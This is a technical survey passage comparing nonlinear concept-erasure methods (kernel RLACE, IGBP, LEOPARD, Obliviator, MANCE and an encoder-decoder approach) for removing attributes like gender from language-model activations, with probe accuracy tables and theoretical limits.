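Nonlinear erasers can bring the accuracy of strong probes close to chance, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they remove a concept completely. They also usually destroy more of the activation than linear erasers do. In one comparison by Simai and colleagues, two methods brought the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT's activations to within about two points of chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from about 80% to 74% with one method and to 56% with the other.

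### The whole distribution has to match

To hide a concept from every probe, an edit must give the activations the same distribution for every label, not only the same mean. A reversible edit can't do this, because it leaves the mutual information between activation and concept unchanged. Simai and colleagues tested this on MiMiC, an affine edit that matches the means and covariances of two classes, using activations from prompts labelled toxic or non-toxic. New probes predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after the edit. When they reversed the edit first, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited activations. A projection can't be reversed this way, because it maps different activations to the same point.

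### Erasing linearly in a larger feature space

Early nonlinear erasers used kernels. A kernel k(x, x′) equals the dot product of two longer vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′), which contain nonlinear features of the activations. Kernel versions of SAL and RLACE apply a linear eraser to φ(x) instead of x.

Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against linear probes in the chosen feature space. In the earlier example, x is 1 or −1 in class A and 0, 2 or −2 in class B, with mean zero and variance one in both. If φ(x) = (x, x²), both features have the same average in the two classes, so a linear eraser changes nothing. A probe using a different kernel that includes x⁴ can still detect the concept, because x⁴ averages 1 in class A and 4 in class B. A nonlinear probe on the original two features can also detect it, since x² equals 1 only in class A.

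Erasing a concept from a Gaussian kernel's features doesn't guarantee that it is hidden from nonlinear probes, even though the kernel has infinitely many features. If all those features had equal class averages before any edit, the two classes would have the same distribution. A kernel eraser instead makes the averages equal by deleting the directions in which they differ. The remaining features can still differ in spread between the classes, just as activations can after LEACE.

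*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) compares the kernel version of RLACE with linear erasers and with its own method, IGBP. The table shows how accurately new nonlinear probes predicted the concept and, for the last two datasets, task accuracy.

| Edit | Gender, GloVe vectors | Gender, biographies | Profession | Dialect, tweets | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
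| None | 100% | 99.3% | 79.9% | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| INLP | 94.4% | 95.8% | 75.7% | 62.3% | 69.6% |
| RLACE | 92.5% | 98.6% | 79.8% | 61.9% | 73.0% |
| Kernel RLACE | 96.2% | 97.4% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 72.9% |
| IGBP | 69.9% | 69.7% | 78.8% | 56.5% | 72.9% |

Kernel RLACE left more of the concept in place than INLP did on all three datasets. Iskander and colleagues add that Kernel RLACE's protection can fail even against the same type of kernel with different settings.

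Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier reported that an RBF-kernel support vector machine performed at chance on GloVe vectors after INLP, while the same type of classifier scored 94.4% in the GloVe column here. The two studies may have run INLP differently, but the gap makes it more likely that poor settings caused the first classifier to fail.

### Moving activations to a nonlinear boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) generalises INLP to nonlinear probes. Let f(x) be a neural network's score for an activation, positive for one label and negative for the other. The network is undecided where f(x) = 0. IGBP moves each activation towards that boundary:

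x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖².

IGBP uses the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest, to move each activation toward the probe's decision boundary. For a linear probe, this step is INLP's orthogonal projection. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so if the step stays inside one region, it lands exactly on the boundary and repeating it changes nothing. IGBP then trains a new network on the edited activations and repeats the process.

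IGBP's step grows with the probe's score. Following the gradient of log loss instead would barely move the activations that reveal the concept most clearly, because when a probe is 99% sure of the correct label, that gradient is only 1% as large as ∇f(x).

In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 9, a good probe computes f(x) = |x| − 1.57. IGBP moves every positive x to 1.57 and every negative x to −1.57. The classes then have identical distributions, but the edit also destroys any other information in the size of x.

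With more coordinates, the two classes can land on different parts of the boundary, where a new probe may still separate them. IGBP therefore has no guarantee against probes other than the ones it trained. On the biographies, it left gender predictable at about 16 points above chance, but it lowered profession accuracy by only about one point and reduced the typical gap between men and women from 15.6 to 9.9 points. Using wider or deeper networks inside IGBP reduced the gap only slightly further. Every new activation also has to pass through the whole sequence of trained networks.

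### How far can one orthogonal projection go?

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces LEOPARD, which learns a single orthogonal projection that makes the whole class distributions match. It measures their difference by the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

MMD² = ‖E[φ(Px) | Z = 1] − E[φ(Px) | Z = 0]‖².

With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only when the projected activations have the same distribution in both classes. Unlike the kernel erasers above, LEOPARD edits the activation itself and uses the kernel only to compare the results.

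The user chooses how many dimensions r to keep. Training adjusts a matrix U with r columns, and the projection is P = UUᵀ. A penalty keeps the columns close to perpendicular and of length one, so P is approximately idempotent when training ends. The method then replaces P with the nearest exact orthogonal projection. The researchers note that this correction may weaken the erasure. They got the best results by first removing the linear information with an orthogonal version of LEACE. The two steps combine into one orthogonal projection.

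On BERT's activations for biographies, a projection that kept 150 of 768 dimensions reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where chance is 53.5%. Its accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1%. A single projection can therefore nearly hide gender from this nonlinear probe, but it has to delete about 80% of the dimensions, whereas LEACE deletes one.

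Gender was easier to remove from word vectors than dialect was from tweets. Keeping 125 of 300 dimensions reduced a probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words to 51.8%, while the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. For tweets, a probe still identified dialect with 57.2% accuracy when 15 dimensions were left, against a chance level of 50%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier methods that edit activations with neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, did better on both measures, with 53.7% accuracy for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that a linear edit is poorly suited to a concept encoded nonlinearly.

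These leakage figures are probably too low. KRaM left only 2.9 points of gender leakage in this study, but at least 8 points on the same dataset when Akbari and colleagues tested it with their ten probes. Differences in how the two teams ran KRaM may explain part of the gap.

### Penalising statistical dependence

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a neural network to edit the activations and penalises any dependence on the concept that remains. It measures this dependence with HSIC, the kernel measure introduced earlier. For n examples, the usual estimate is

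HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K contains the kernel similarity of every pair of activations, and L contains the similarity of their labels, for example 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones, subtracts the averages.

Whether HSIC detects a concept depends on the kernel, as the square with matching labels on opposite corners shows. After centring, L is ½ for matching pairs and −½ for other pairs. The trace is therefore half the difference between the total similarity of matching pairs and that of other pairs. If similarity is the dot product, both totals are zero, so HSIC is zero and misses the concept, as a linear probe does. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/4), the totals are 4.54 and 2.94, and HSIC is 0.05.

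Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a network that lowers the HSIC between the edited activations and the concept, while keeping their HSIC with the original activations, the previous round's activations and, if available, the task labels high.
2. Find nonlinear functions of the result that have zero covariance with the concept's features but covary strongly with the information to keep. Use these functions as the coordinates for the next round.

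Akbari and colleagues' method reduced all ten of their probes to near-chance accuracy on all three datasets. It kept more task information when it had the task labels, and also when the activations came from models larger than BERT. With task labels and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, hiding gender only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting profession.

However, a low HSIC does not always mean that the concept is gone. Simai and colleagues prove that shrinking the activations can bring HSIC as close to zero as desired without removing any information. In the square, dividing all coordinates by ten reduces HSIC from 0.05 to about 0.00001 if the kernel stays the same, but each corner still determines its label. Their method therefore rescales each edited activation to length one before computing HSIC and readjusts the kernel's width for each batch of data.

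By the same argument, a high HSIC between the edited and original activations does not mean that the edit has preserved the most information. Obliviator relies on this measure to limit the loss of other information when there are no task labels.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

*MANCE* starts from the hypothesis that natural activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Edits that stay near this surface should do less damage to other information. The method, also called MANCE, trains a neural network probe and edits each activation x in three steps:

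1. Find the nearest neighbours of x among the unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
2. Project the probe's gradient onto these directions, and give more weight to those with more variation. Scale the result to a unit vector û.
3. Replace x with x − λ(û·x)û, where the step is no longer than 10% of the average distance to the neighbours.

MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds. If λ were 1, each edit would be an orthogonal projection that deletes the component along û, a direction that differs for each activation. But λ averaged about 29, so many steps reversed that component and made it larger. The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and the covariance step described earlier.

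The researchers also tested a version without the surface constraint, which did much worse. They attribute the difference to the constraint, but the test doesn't isolate its effect. The unconstrained version used λ = 29.3 for every activation and didn't limit the step length. MANCE uses a small λ when the component along û is large, so a fixed λ can move such activations much too far. Oversized steps may account for some or all of the damage.

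### Comparing methods under equal damage budgets

The same researchers compared the methods on the 39 combinations of language model and concept they used to test LEACE. The table shows mean leakage in percentage points under two damage budgets. The number of combinations that stayed within each budget is in brackets, and the last column counts those within half a point of chance.

| Method | 1-point budget | 5-point budget | At chance, 5-point budget |
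|---|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 13 |
| MANCE++ without the constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) | 11 |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) | 24 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) | 34 |

MANCE++ has the lowest leakage, but it covers fewer combinations than Obliviator under the strict one-point budget. Its advantage was largest for gender. With a five-point budget, it reduced gender leakage to chance in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. With a one-point budget, MANCE++ did so in only three models.

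The averages can mislead because they exclude every combination that exceeds the budget. Without the constraint, mean leakage rises from 5.7 to 10.0 as the budget loosens, because harder cases enter the average.

The effect was clearer for the 40 facial attributes when the researchers measured damage on the five attributes most correlated with each. LEACE with the covariance step is a single fixed edit, so the budget changes only which attributes are included in its mean leakage. That mean was 0.5 points over the 12 attributes within a one-point budget and 5.1 points over all 40 within a ten-point budget. With a one-point budget, Obliviator's mean leakage was zero, but only two attributes qualified, while MANCE++ averaged 0.5 points over 19. With a five-point budget, Obliviator averaged zero over 30 attributes and MANCE++ averaged 2.5 points over 38.

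*MANCE* reports conflicting results for Obliviator on text. One table shows zero leakage on the 13 combinations within a five-point budget, while another shows 4.0 points on all 39. The second is more plausible, because the detailed results include 24.6 points of leakage within that budget for gender in Mistral 7B.

MANCE's lead also warrants caution because its developers ran the whole comparison and used few training examples for each combination. Obliviator may need more data than that because it estimates dependence from samples.

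For each budget, the researchers reported the round with the lowest leakage on the test examples, which also favours methods that produce many edits. The earlier LEACE results showed that their probe sometimes fails to learn and so scores exactly at chance. If this happened independently in only 5% of rounds, 60 rounds would include at least one such failure 95% of the time. LEACE produces a single edit, so it has only one opportunity to benefit from such a failure.

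The budget protects only the label it measures. Erasing safety with MANCE++ changed the probe's accuracy on helpfulness by 0.0 points in 10 of 13 models. The edit may have left helpfulness intact, but the same result would appear if the probe could barely predict helpfulness before the edit.

MANCE is also much slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes in a timing test where LEACE took four seconds. It also needs the original activations to find neighbours for each new activation.

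### Separating the concept from everything else

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler way to decide what an eraser should keep. An encoder compresses the activation X into a code X′ of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs X from the code and the concept's label Z. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ HSIC(X′, Z).

The decoder receives the label separately, so the code doesn't need to store it. The first term favours codes that keep all other information, and the second penalises any remaining dependence on the label.

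Their main theorem covers the ideal case. If X′ is a function of X and is independent of Z, then

I(X; X′) = H(X | Z) − H(X | X′, Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the activation once the label is known. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so the code keeps as much information as any independent code can.

On BERT's activations for biographies, the method kept profession accuracy at 74% while reducing gender accuracy to about 56% (chance is 53.7%). At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. On activations from a LLaMA model, the method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%. Simai and colleagues trained each setting five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. They did not compare the method with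 MANCE.

The results also depended on the probe. On one set of tweets, a neural network predicted dialect from the codes with 52.9% accuracy, while a classifier that used the nearest training examples reached 57.3%. Chance was 50.1%.

They also tested for independence without training a classifier, using a *permutation test*, which compares the measured HSIC with its values when the labels are shuffled. They ran the test on 20 separate samples from each of two sets of tweets, with a threshold that would wrongly reject independence in about one sample out of 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test did not reject independence in any sample. With 5,000, it rejected independence in 13 samples from one set and 10 from the other. The method had greatly reduced the dependence on dialect, but some remained.

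Experiments on the network itself pose another problem, because later layers require activations of the original size. *MANCE* notes that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions. Simai and colleagues' decoder restores the original size, but its reconstruction errors can be severe. When they replaced the final activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B at every step of text generation, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the activations without changing the concept did similar damage. Using a code of 2,048 numbers and training on activations from more positions in each prompt reduced perplexity to 10.9.

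### Why some loss is unavoidable

Even a perfect eraser has to remove task information when the concept and the task are correlated. In the earlier example, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. If the edited activations are independent of gender, any classifier that uses only them must label the same share q of men and women as surgeons. It therefore misclassifies at least |0.8 − q| of the men and |q − 0.2| of the women. These two error rates add up to at least 0.6, and there are equal numbers of men and women, so accuracy can't exceed 70%.

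If the two groups have shares a and b, the limit is 1 − |a − b|/2. The limit is 100% when the shares are equal. It depends only on the labels, so a better eraser or network cannot raise it.

This helps to interpret the fall in sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67% when Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove dialect from unbalanced tweets. If the test tweets had the same 80–20 imbalance as the training tweets, sentiment accuracy could not have exceeded 70% under any method that hid dialect completely. INLP may therefore have destroyed less of the sentiment information unrelated to dialect than the drop suggests.

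Akbari and colleagues also found that the trade-off got worse as they made such tweets more unbalanced. They attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC, but the limit would produce the same pattern even with perfect estimates. They conclude from the mild loss on DeepSeek's activations that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent. That conclusion is reasonable for losses beyond the limit, which vary between models and methods.

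Simai and colleagues examined the trade-off in a simulation with three hidden quantities, one of which they tied more and more closely to the concept. Their method kept a neural network probe's accuracy at chance throughout. The codes preserved the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly, but lost more information about the third as its tie to the concept strengthened.

### Is general nonlinear erasure possible?

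Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general without knowledge of how the data were generated. For example, suppose part of an activation is an encrypted record of a person's gender and profession. Without the key, every practical probe for gender performs at chance, so an eraser trained against such probes has no error to correct, even though anyone with the key could still read the gender. Deleting the whole record would remove the gender but also the profession. Someone who knew how the record was made could decrypt it, delete the gender and encrypt the rest again.

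The conjecture concerns arbitrary data, and real activations are probably easier to edit. A network's later layers have to use what the earlier ones compute, so training is unlikely to produce anything like encryption. Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear erasers may be unnecessary for deep networks, because networks often store features in linear subspaces. But the leakage after LEACE in 13 language models is evidence against that suggestion when the aim is to hide a concept.

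The newer methods can remove much of this nonlinear information from real activations, but they don't refute the conjecture. Simai and colleagues' theorem relies on an assumption about how the data arose, namely that a concept and an independent set of other factors together determine each activation. The experimental results for Obliviator and MANCE depend on the particular probes used, and a probe would also score at chance on the encrypted record.
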